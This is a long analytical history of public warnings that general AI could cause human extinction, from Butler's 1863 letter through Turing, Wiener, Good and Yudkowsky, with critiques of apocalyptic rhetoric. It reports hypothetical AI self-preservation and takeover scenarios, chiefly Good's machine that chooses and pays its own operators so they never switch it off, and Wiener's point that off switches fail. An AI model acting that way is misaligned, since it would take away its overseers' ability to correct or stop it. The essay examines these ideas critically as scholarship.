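# Predictions of catastrophe from general AI: their history, the arguments against them and their effect on public hope

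## What a warning of AI catastrophe says and how it is phrased

Predictions of catastrophe from general AI are public claims that artificial intelligence able to match people at every kind of intellectual work will probably wipe out humanity or end human control of the future for good. Writers have made such claims in some form since 1863, and in September 2026 they reached the front pages. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how people outside the AI companies increasingly hear them as a safety alarm and less as a thought experiment about probabilities, much as passengers would react if Boeing's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The claims differ considerably between speakers, and a few terms are needed to tell them apart.

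Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. Journalists often use a looser definition. Roose (2023), in the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, required only that the system match or exceed people "at a wide variety of tasks", so a machine could qualify while failing at many others. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Predictions of extinction mostly concern superintelligence and treat AGI as the step before it, on the reasoning that a machine able to do all human intellectual work could also design its successor.

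Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. The standard illustration, retold in an essay in Skeptic, comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine with the sole goal of making paperclips runs out of raw material and uses whatever atoms it can reach, including those in people. It does this without malice, because its goal takes no account of people. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that "misalignment" can be a euphemism for biased decisions about someone's job or credit. They add that the word suggests a simple fit between two well-defined things, when it is often unclear whose preferences the machine should follow and how to combine preferences that conflict.

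Skeptic quotes Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens "the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or would otherwise permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. This is narrower than the ordinary idea of a catastrophe, since it would exclude a disaster that killed half of humanity but left the rest able to rebuild. It is also wider, since it could include permanent subjection to machines even if nobody died.

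P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's subjective estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Two people who both answer 10% may have different disasters and decades in mind. People who give a high figure are often called "doomers", a mostly hostile label.

### The parts of a catastrophe claim

Catastrophism is the public stance that general AI is likely to cause a catastrophe soon and that drastic action is needed. The term does not imply that the prediction is true or false. A catastrophist claim has five parts: the size of the harm, how soon it would come, how likely it is, the speaker's authority, and what the speaker demands.

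Each part of a warning can vary independently of the others. Astronomers expect the ageing Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable, a harm of the largest size and close to certain, but so distant that they call for no action. A union leader who says that AI will take half of all office jobs within two years, and wants a ban, predicts a much smaller harm but places it soon and demands a drastic response. Authority differs from the other parts because a speaker's standing has no bearing on what the machines will do. It is included because few listeners can check the technical argument, so most have to decide whom to believe.

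A warning of AI catastrophe combines a proposition with a stance. The proposition is that AI will cause a catastrophe of a certain size, with a certain probability, within a certain time. The stance is the act of asserting this in public, in urgent terms, with a demand attached. Either can be sound without the other. If the proposition were true, but public alarm pushed governments to race for the technology or convinced listeners that nothing could help, someone who spread the alarm would have been right about AI but wrong to speak in that way. A volcanologist who reads the instruments correctly, judges an eruption likely and tells a town to evacuate has acted well even if the volcano does not erupt. A warning may also turn out false because people heeded it.

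Facts about how AI systems learn and behave help show whether the proposition is true. Judging whether the stance is wise also requires knowing how audiences respond, for example whether frightened people act or give up.

### Two warnings from 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

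The sentence names extinction as the harm but says almost nothing about how likely it is. "The risk" implies only a chance above zero, so a signatory who put that chance at 1% could sign as honestly as one who put it at 90%. The sentence also gives no date. It calls for priority but proposes no measures, so supporters and opponents of a pause, a licence or a treaty could all sign. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that this was deliberate. The organisers wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies, and Hendrycks thought that a long list of interventions would dilute the message.

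The statement's persuasive force therefore comes mostly from its signatories. More than 350 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety writes in the preamble that one aim is to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously. When a worry is common knowledge, each person who holds it knows that the others do too, and can voice it without standing alone.

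The statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war concerns priority. It places the risk of extinction from AI among the problems the world should work on, without equating these risks in probability or size. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued the same day, blurred this distinction with its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The sentence that people signed is more modest than the headline and falls short of catastrophism, because a person could sign it while believing that catastrophe is unlikely, distant and preventable by ordinary regulation.

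Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had published a far stronger warning in TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just called on AI laboratories to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

Yudkowsky writes that if anyone builds an AI of more than human intelligence in conditions resembling those of 2023, the "most likely result" is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". At one point he includes all other biological life as well. The claim is conditional and allows some doubt, though not much, since he also calls the outcome obvious. Towards the end he keeps the condition but drops "most likely", writing "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". A reader who remembers only the last lines will think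 the prediction is more certain than the earlier sentence makes it.

Yudkowsky gives no date in the article either, but he suggests in other ways that catastrophe is near. He estimates that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, warns that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing, and writes of the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth while thinking that she will not get the chance to grow up. The passage about the daughter is more vivid than a date and much harder to hold anyone to, but it implies that the end will come within perhaps fifteen years.

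Yudkowsky appeals to the authority of "many researchers steeped in these issues, including myself", and says that more of them dare to admit their fears in private than in public. TIME's editors support his own authority in an author note, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which credits him with work on aligning AGI since 2001 and a reputation as a founder of the field. The appeal to private opinion is weak because readers cannot check it. The list of signatures two months later provided some public evidence, though only for the weaker claim.

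The two texts differ most in their demands. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, a limit, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone may use for a training run, and the tracking of every specialised chip sold. He argues that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear exchange. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In a note of 31 March, now appended to a copy of the TIME article, Yudkowsky replied that he meant a conventional strike, carried out even if the country threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons. He also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

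The case for this demand depends heavily on the estimated probability of catastrophe. Accepting some risk of nuclear war to stop a training run makes sense only to someone who thinks the training run is the greater danger. A reader who agrees that superintelligence could kill everyone, but puts the chance at one in a thousand, has far less reason to accept the airstrikes. Much of the dispute over the article's tone came from disagreement about that probability.

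### The comparison with religious apocalypse

Texts like Yudkowsky's sound familiar to many scholars of religion and rhetoric. In an abstract for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, Steve Rayner noted that prophecies of doom typically involve a more-than-human force and a moral command to reform. He argued that modern warnings keep these traits while claiming a scientific basis.

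*Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), by the rhetorician Stephen O'Leary, gives the fullest account of how such arguments persuade. O'Leary asked what arguments had won over believers in prophecy, rather than treating them as merely irrational. According to a summary of the book in *The Long View*, apocalyptic speakers engage their audiences on evil, time and authority. People want to know why evil exists, and the apocalyptic answer is that it will not exist for long, because time itself is about to end. The speaker needs the authority to make that claim. O'Leary also distinguished a tragic form, in which the end is fixed, from a comic form, in which people have made a mistake and can still correct it.

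Time and authority are easy to find in both 2023 texts. The Center's sentence fits the comic form because it treats the risk as something people can mitigate, while Yudkowsky's article is mostly tragic, with one narrow and improbable way out. Evil fits badly, because an apocalypse in the religious sense separates the good from the wicked, as Berger stresses in *Ends and Means*, a review of O'Leary and two other writers. Yudkowsky's machine "does not love you, nor does it hate you", and it kills the innocent along with everyone else. Berger's main complaint against O'Leary was that a theory of argument leaves out desire, the joy with which some believers picture the end of a world they hate. The TIME article expresses grief and none of that joy.

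In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci examined popular science books on robotics and AI and found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. This is a good description of writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who looked forward to a paradise of machine intelligence. It fits people who fear extinction much less well, because they foresee no new world or better bodies. The phrase "apocalyptic AI" is now used for both groups, and critics who use Geraci's findings about the hopeful writers to explain the fearful ones are applying them to a different group.

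Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, combines the optimists and the pessimists in one pattern of six stages: a spoiled world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia. The essay takes the spoiled world and the utopia from the optimists and the mortal danger from the pessimists, so hardly any single speaker fits the whole pattern. Thelot illustrates the danger and the rescue with an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment. An accurate warning about a real asteroid would fit the same pattern, so the pattern cannot be used to distinguish accurate warnings from false ones.

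In *Prophetic memory*, the media scholar Lagerkvist, the biblical scholar Scheuer and the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that leading voices on AI repeat the style of the Hebrew prophets, mostly without knowing it. They build on the idea of implicit collective memory, meaning patterns that a society reuses without noticing. They compare the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself" to Jeremiah's vision of heavens without light. They link a phrase used by Sam Altman of OpenAI, "we'll see in the coming years", to two Hebrew titles for a prophet that mean "seer". They also note, as sceptics of the warnings tend not to, that even a prophet of doom in the Hebrew Bible gave grounds for hope, since a warning implied that people could still avert the disaster or that some would survive it.

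Lagerkvist and colleagues closely read posts, books, interviews and press reports. They searched for texts that combined AI with apocalypse, doomsday scenarios or end times, starting with the figures most prominent in the international press in 2023 and following leads from there. They say they do not aim at a comprehensive analysis. Such material can show in detail how apocalyptic language works, but not how common it is, because the search selected for it. Without a comparison group, it also cannot show that people who speak about AI use more of this language than epidemiologists or central bankers do. The researchers also interpret some of the evidence so loosely that it is hard to see what a prominent speaker could say that would not fit. They concede that Altman's phrasing may sound commonplace but reply that the speaker's standing makes the difference. When Harari denies being a prophet,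 they count the denial as prophetic too, because Amos made the same one.

In *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, the political theorist Ben Jones (2022) identifies a logical flaw in the usual argument that a religious tradition influenced a text. The argument is that if the tradition influenced the text, the text will contain images like those of the tradition, and since it does contain them, the tradition must have influenced it. The conclusion does not follow, because the images can have other sources. Wars and plagues, for example, supply images of catastrophe to people who have never read the Bible. One of Jones's cases is George W. Bush's remark in October 2001 that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". Two scholars took this as an allusion to the Book of Revelation, but the simpler reading is that Bush was referring to the caves where the Taliban hid.

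Jones proposes to speak of influence only where a secular author explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas, and otherwise to admit that nobody can know. Neither of the 2023 texts contains such a mention, and Lagerkvist and colleagues accept that none of their speakers openly claims the prophetic tradition. Jones grants that the rule will miss influence that really is unconscious. But Judith Shklar and Hans Blumenberg warned in the 1960s that scholars were blurring distinct traditions of thought by using such labels loosely, and Blumenberg saw that the charge of hidden religion could be used as a weapon against modern ideas. He also distinguished religious prophecy, which tells of an event that breaks into history from outside, from the modern idea of progress, which extends something already at work in the present. Warnings about AI, right or wrong, mostly follow the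 second pattern, since they are based on the growing abilities of existing machines.

Even proof that old prophecies influenced the warnings would not show whether the warnings are true. Thelot concludes, as many readers would, that the similarities indicate that the warnings matter less for policy and more as an expression of ancient anxieties. This is the genetic fallacy, which judges a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. *Apocalyptic Argument and the Anticipation of Catastrophe* (O'Leary 1997) examines a prediction of an earthquake at New Madrid, Missouri, that caused panic across the American Midwest in December 1990. It finds the same patterns of reasoning in the debate as in religious apocalyptic. The earthquake did not come, but the fault zone is real and had produced very large earthquakes in 1811 and 1812. To learn whether another was due, people had to ask seismologists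 rather than analyze the rhetoric.

The philosopher Neil Levy considers a more careful version of the objection in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *dreaming of the end of the world* (2024). He asks whether we should discount predictions of doom because something in human beings makes them attractive, and answers that to some degree we probably should. A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that people are more likely to issue it when the danger is real than when it is not. If an old and appealing story leads them to issue it equally often in both cases, the warning is not evidence of danger. A listener should then return to their estimate from before the warning, but not go below it. The discount does not apply to the speaker's arguments, which a listener can examine without trusting the speaker. The essay in Skeptic objects to "apocalyptic rhetoric" and separately gives seven reasons for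 doubting the prediction itself, which would be just as strong or weak if Yudkowsky had written plainly.

A warning's likeness to religious stories about the end of the world is a reasonable prompt to recheck its estimates. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay from the effective altruism community, suggests that implicit religious narratives led the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the danger of AI relative to climate change. That is possible, but James Hughes argues in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* that old patterns of thinking about the end of the world lead people to underestimate catastrophic risks as well as overestimate them, and to become fatalistic about reducing them. Someone who expects technology to deliver paradise has also inherited a religious story, and may dismiss a real danger because of it.

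## Alarm about thinking machines, 1863 to 1980

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler was a young Englishman who had come to the colony in 1859 and read Darwin's *Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived. He observed that machines had improved much faster than animals or plants ever had, and that engineers kept giving them more power and more ability to regulate themselves. He thought self-regulation would be to machines what intellect had been to people. "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race," he wrote. He ended by demanding "war to the death" against machines, with every one destroyed, and argued that anyone who called this impossible only showed that humanity's servitude had already begun.

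In the letter, Butler expected the machines to be calm, free of greed and kind to people, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off than before. The harm Butler described was permanent subjection in a distant future, with nobody killed. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints the letter and introduces him as a forerunner of Yudkowsky who foresaw "hostile creatures", but the text does not support that summary.

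It is less clear how seriously Butler meant his call for war. Most likely he was joking about the war but serious about the question of where machines were leading. He wrote that humanity would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines", regretted that their courtship still seemed remote, and offered the whole subject "gratis" to the Philosophical Society. He also called for war after describing life under the machines as comfortable. But *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) shows that he kept returning to the question for a decade. In a second letter, from 1865, he took nearly the opposite view, that machines are extensions of the human body and improve the species. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he worried again, this time that machines live on people like parasites and that human bodies would waste away from lack of use. In a preface to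 the second edition he denied that the chapters on machines were meant to ridicule Darwin.

Later writers took up the idea mainly in fiction. E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence on his work, wrote "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people who depend on one machine for everything die when it breaks down. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, is about artificial workers who rise against their makers. The public already knew stories of machines overthrowing their makers by the time engineers built the first electronic computers.

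### The "electronic brain"

The US Army and the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia unveiled ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator, on 14 February 1946. The mathematician Arthur Burks told reporters there that he would add 5,000 numbers, and the machine finished in one second. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of an artillery shell that would have spent 30 seconds in the air.

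Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, examined 43 newspaper and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947 about the ENIAC computer. Headline writers called it a "magic brain" and a "robot brain", and a Philadelphia paper wrote that it "Thinks Faster than Einstein". Most of this was admiration. Even the Los Alamos Times, which called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein", was praising its speed and accuracy.

Open alarm was easier to find in coverage of later machines. In October 1946 Viscount Mountbatten, the former Allied commander in South-East Asia, announced "a revolution of the mind" in a speech that newspapers reported around the world. He said that machines already had memory and that engineers were designing some that would exercise choice and judgement and play "a rather mediocre game of chess". Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* collects press reactions to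 such claims over the next few years. Journalists wrote that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control", that people might become "degenerate serfs" or die out as victims of their own inventions, and that thinking machines would make many essential workers redundant. When the public first saw a pilot model of the ACE, a computer that Alan Turing had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

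The engineers objected to the word "brain". The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, protested against the headline "An Electronic Brain" in a letter to the London Times, which printed it under the heading "A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, told a schoolchild who had written to him that the machine could do arithmetic but not algebra, so the country would need more people trained in mathematics. Their sponsors were less careful, and a British government department used the phrase "a New Automatic Brain" in the title of its press release on the ACE.

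Martin concludes that these headlines shaped public attitudes to computers for decades, but the evidence is weak. The articles came from the inventors' papers in a court case, Martin analysed mostly the headlines, and nobody had asked newspaper readers in 1946 what they thought.

### Turing on machines taking control

Turing gave two talks on BBC radio in 1951 that people still quote on both sides of the argument. In the first, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he said that a machine able to think might think better than we do. Even if people kept it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would, "as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us, which he said troubles nobody because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost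 certainly come within the next thousand years.

Turing gave the second talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), on The '51 Society, a programme in which a panel debated what the guest had said. He argued that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

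Taken literally, this is a short argument with stated premises. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, lists it as an early statement that a machine takeover could follow quickly once machines can think. Others read it as a joke, and *Mocking AI Panic* (Proudfoot, 2015) describes Turing's response to such fears as gentle mockery, though with a serious edge. Oxford University Press likewise treats the talks as satire on newspaper panic, and notes that Turing cited a satirical novel and called the danger "remote".

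Both points are weaker than they look. The full phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote", and Turing went on to say that the prospect could certainly give us anxiety. The blog post also takes the reference to *Erewhon* as a sign that the remark about pigs and rats was ironic, but Turing made the two remarks in different broadcasts. In the second, he predicted that intellectuals would resist such machines for fear of losing their jobs. He was plainly joking, but his jokes were mostly aimed at people who assumed that nothing could ever rival their minds, and they work only if the possibility is real. On either reading, Turing was not a catastrophist, since he allowed up to a thousand years for the machines to arrive and did not ask anyone to stop building them.

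### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He made a much fuller case for alarm in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which the journal Science published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He first rejected the common reassurance that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, so its makers can always step in.

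Wiener began with machines that learn. A simple program for a board game scores each possible move, using fixed weights for factors such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to best fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of practice, such a program could beat its own programmer at checkers. By then the programmer no longer knew many of the steps the program used to choose its moves, and so did not have fully effective control of it.

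That loss matters because machines are fast. People may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts too slowly to keep the car from hitting a wall. An off switch does not solve the problem, because the operator has to know when to use it. An operator without that knowledge is like a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his limbs.

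A machine that nobody can correct in time will carry out the goal it was given, which may not be the one its owners intended. Wiener's everyday example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. Bostrom's paperclip machine is a later, more extreme version of this example. In a more serious example, Wiener thought it likely that someone would use a learning machine to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. The machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to teach it would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt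 must first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want.

Wiener described what people now call misalignment. His argument doesn't require a machine that hates people, has a will of its own or is generally more intelligent than they are, and he thought the brain would remain superior at the higher levels of logic for a long time. He presented the danger as conditional and gave it no probability or date.

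Norbert Wiener's remedy was also far from Butler's. In February 1964, a few weeks before his death, U.S. News & World Report published an interview with him under the headline *Machines Smarter Than Men?* He said that if man is not smarter than the machine, the result will be "suicide" and not assassination. He saw the danger in intellectual laziness and the worship of gadgets. Robots taking over the earth were science fiction, he said, unless people decided to leave everything to them. He compared knowledge of computers to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate, which nobody could give back, but he insisted that people need not use every machine they can build. Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, told the magazine that trying to stop computers was like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and that people could only build dams to control the flow.

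Wiener's warning also reached people who did not read *Science*. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) quotes a comic poem of 1961 by Felicia Lamport in which thinking machines outwit their masters until scientists fear "they'll make mincemeat of Wieners". The paper discusses Wiener's essay alongside the period's fear of automation and, above all, of nuclear weapons. By then leaders had only minutes to decide on a missile attack and could not call it back, so people could easily imagine a machine that acted too fast for its owners. *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) and *Colossus* (1970), a film about a defence computer that takes over the world, drew on the same fears.

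### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program of the time, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960 with an article subtitled "A Refutation". Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer has set. He accepted that a program might change its own rules, and even the rules for changing those rules, but argued that this would never give it a will of its own. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

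In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported a longer version of Samuel's argument. Samuel said his program beat him because it had a perfect memory and great speed, and that it used no technique beyond human understanding. He agreed that computers would one day program other computers and design more powerful ones. But people would first have to show computers how, and people would need a still deeper understanding to do that, so man "will necessarily be on top". Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

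Burck also cited an estimate by others that copying the brain would cost more than a billion billion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. At those prices, the same article's figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each give a total of about 10 billion dollars, so the estimate was too high by a factor of about a hundred million.

Samuel's reply works well against Butler's story of a rival species with its own ambitions, but it largely fails to answer Wiener. The bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what the program specifies. A goal set by a human can still do harm if it is stated badly. Samuel answered the claim about control by saying that the makers of a learning program understand how it learns. This was reasonable for a checkers program with a few dozen weights, but it depends on people's understanding keeping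 up with their machines. Samuel treated that as almost a matter of logic, while Wiener thought it was what was most likely to fail.

Samuel still rejected Wiener's fears twenty years later. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called the fears "largely unjustified". He thought people who followed Wiener were blaming the computer for human failings. He also noted that Wiener had been calm about the future in the early 1950s because Wiener thought computers would stay far simpler than brains. New microchips were closing that gap, Samuel wrote, and he supposed Wiener would have been more worried than ever.

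### Good and Weizenbaum

Most later predictions of extinction rely on an idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. His 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

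If Good was right, the process would no longer need the human designer on whom Samuel relied. Good's argument also has a gap, since it depends on each improvement making the next one about as easy. If each gain in intelligence were harder to find than the last, progress could slow down instead of exploding.

Good saw promise as well as danger in thinking machines. He opened the 1965 paper by saying that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1959 paper, which lukeprog quotes, he had written that the outcome might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1970 he was also disputing the idea that operators could just cut off the power. He argued that a clever machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry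 about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people must closely watch the machine's motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

In 1966 a writer named Cade, quoted by lukeprog, argued that any nation led by a superior machine intelligence would soon dominate the rest. Every major power would then have to choose between handing its government to a machine and submitting to a country that had already done so.

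A different worry did not depend on machines becoming superior to people. Burck described it as the fear that the computer's neat, clean decisions would tempt people to give up moral and social judgements that belonged to them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Fortune that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He thought the danger was that machines did not think this way, and that managers and generals would still use them where a good decision depends on many human motives at once.

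Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became the best-known holder of this view. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. People confided in it even though it understood nothing, and some psychiatrists proposed treating patients with similar programs. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do tasks that call for compassion and wisdom, even if they can. Unlike Good, who feared that machines would become too capable to control, Weizenbaum feared that people would hand over their responsibilities to machines that were not capable enough.

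### What the public thought, and what the industry did

Robert Lee surveyed American attitudes to computers in 1963 and published the results in Public Opinion Quarterly in 1970. Lee asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements and found two separate attitudes behind the answers: that the computer was a beneficial tool, and that it was an "awesome thinking machine". A person could hold both, thinking computers useful and still finding them uncanny.

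Martin lists five of the statements behind the second attitude: computers can think like a human being, they make you feel machines can be smarter than people, there is no limit to what they can do, electronic brains are "kind of strange and frightening", and they stagger the imagination. Only one mentions fear and none mentions disaster, so agreement with them shows awe or unease but not how many people expected a catastrophe.

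Researchers asked about such attitudes again in 1971, 1981 and 1991. Martin writes that "a significant number of people" still held the awesome view each time but gives no percentages, so the account doesn't show whether the view was spreading or fading. The surveys also asked different groups of people. The 1981 study was Australian, and its respondents worried more about losing their jobs, being dehumanised and the control that computers might have over their lives.

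Employment also worried the computer makers. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the research of Charles Yood, a historian who found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases on the subject from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that he isn't paid to think, because the company has an electronic brain for that. Before a firm bought a computer, efficiency experts usually asked clerks to explain their work, and the clerks concluded that their jobs were at risk, whatever management promised.

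The industry responded with a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to dispel the idea that the electronic brain destroyed jobs. A 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies that had installed a large computer gave it some support, finding that only nine of the 2,800 employees affected had been laid off. Yood considers the figure a little misleading because some companies cut jobs without layoffs, by moving staff to other departments and counting on women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

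The makers were partly trying to correct an image that had helped them. Consultants had promised executives that computers would equal or surpass people at a range of business tasks, but by the late 1950s it was clear that the machines did little beyond simple work such as payroll. The message that a computer only does what people tell it to do calmed the staff and also excused the disappointing results. Samuel had made the same point while working for IBM, so he had an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't affect whether his argument was sound.

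### What the alarms predicted, and by when

Few of those who raised the alarm gave a date. Most of the dated forecasts came from researchers who looked forward to thinking machines.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Machines hold supremacy over people | "In the course of ages" | Still open |
| Turing, 1951 | Machines surpass human intelligence, if they ever do | Within a thousand years | Still open |
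| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Wiener's friends, 1960 | Programs play master-level chess | 1970 to 1985 | 1983 |
| Marvin Minsky, by 1964 | A reasonable conversation with a computer | About 1974 | Early 2020s |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Did not happen |

The sceptics' dates were not much better. In 1964 Samuel expected that in about twenty years businessmen would be talking problems over with computers almost as they did with their employees, a prediction some forty years too early. Turing erred in the other direction, saying in 1952 that it would be at least 100 years before a computer passed his test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that people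 in five-minute text conversations picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.

By 1980 no machine had taken control of anything, and office computers had not caused the mass unemployment that newspapers had feared. In 1971, on the 25th anniversary of ENIAC, a New York Times reporter quoted by Martin judged that the computer had been less useful than its supporters supposed and nowhere near as harmful as its detractors claimed. That judgment is stronger evidence against the predictions of rapid job losses than against the warnings of Wiener and Good, which applied only to machines that learned, acted and designed at a level no computer of 1980 could reach.

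In 1970 Good also hoped that by 1980 the people who would have to deal with the danger would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards, and he proposed an association for this purpose. No such association existed by 1980. Yudkowsky's institute, which took up much the same task, was founded in 2000.

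## From the Singularity essay to the alarm of September 2026

Vernor Vinge, a San Diego computer scientist and science fiction writer, revived Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in March 1993. In "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this point the Singularity because older ways of predicting the future would stop working there. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result.

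Vinge thought superhuman machines would give such an advantage in business and war that a ban would only ensure that somebody else built them first, so he did not ask anyone to stop developing them. In 2026, AI companies still gave much the same reason for pressing ahead.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a large audience in April 2000, when Wired published his article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that their products might copy themselves and small groups might make them without rare materials or large factories. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of inquiry, a remedy closer to Butler's than to Wiener's. The article caused a long argument among technologists but had no visible effect on what laboratories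 did.

The people who stayed with the subject founded small organisations. Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first aimed to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, but turned to the dangers within a few years. Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Their readers met on blogs and, from 2009, on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started. The circle was small but well connected. At the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference, the founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors.

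### How the worry became a field

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the worry a long academic treatment, and famous people began to voice it. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Newspapers widely reported both remarks, usually without Bostrom's argument.

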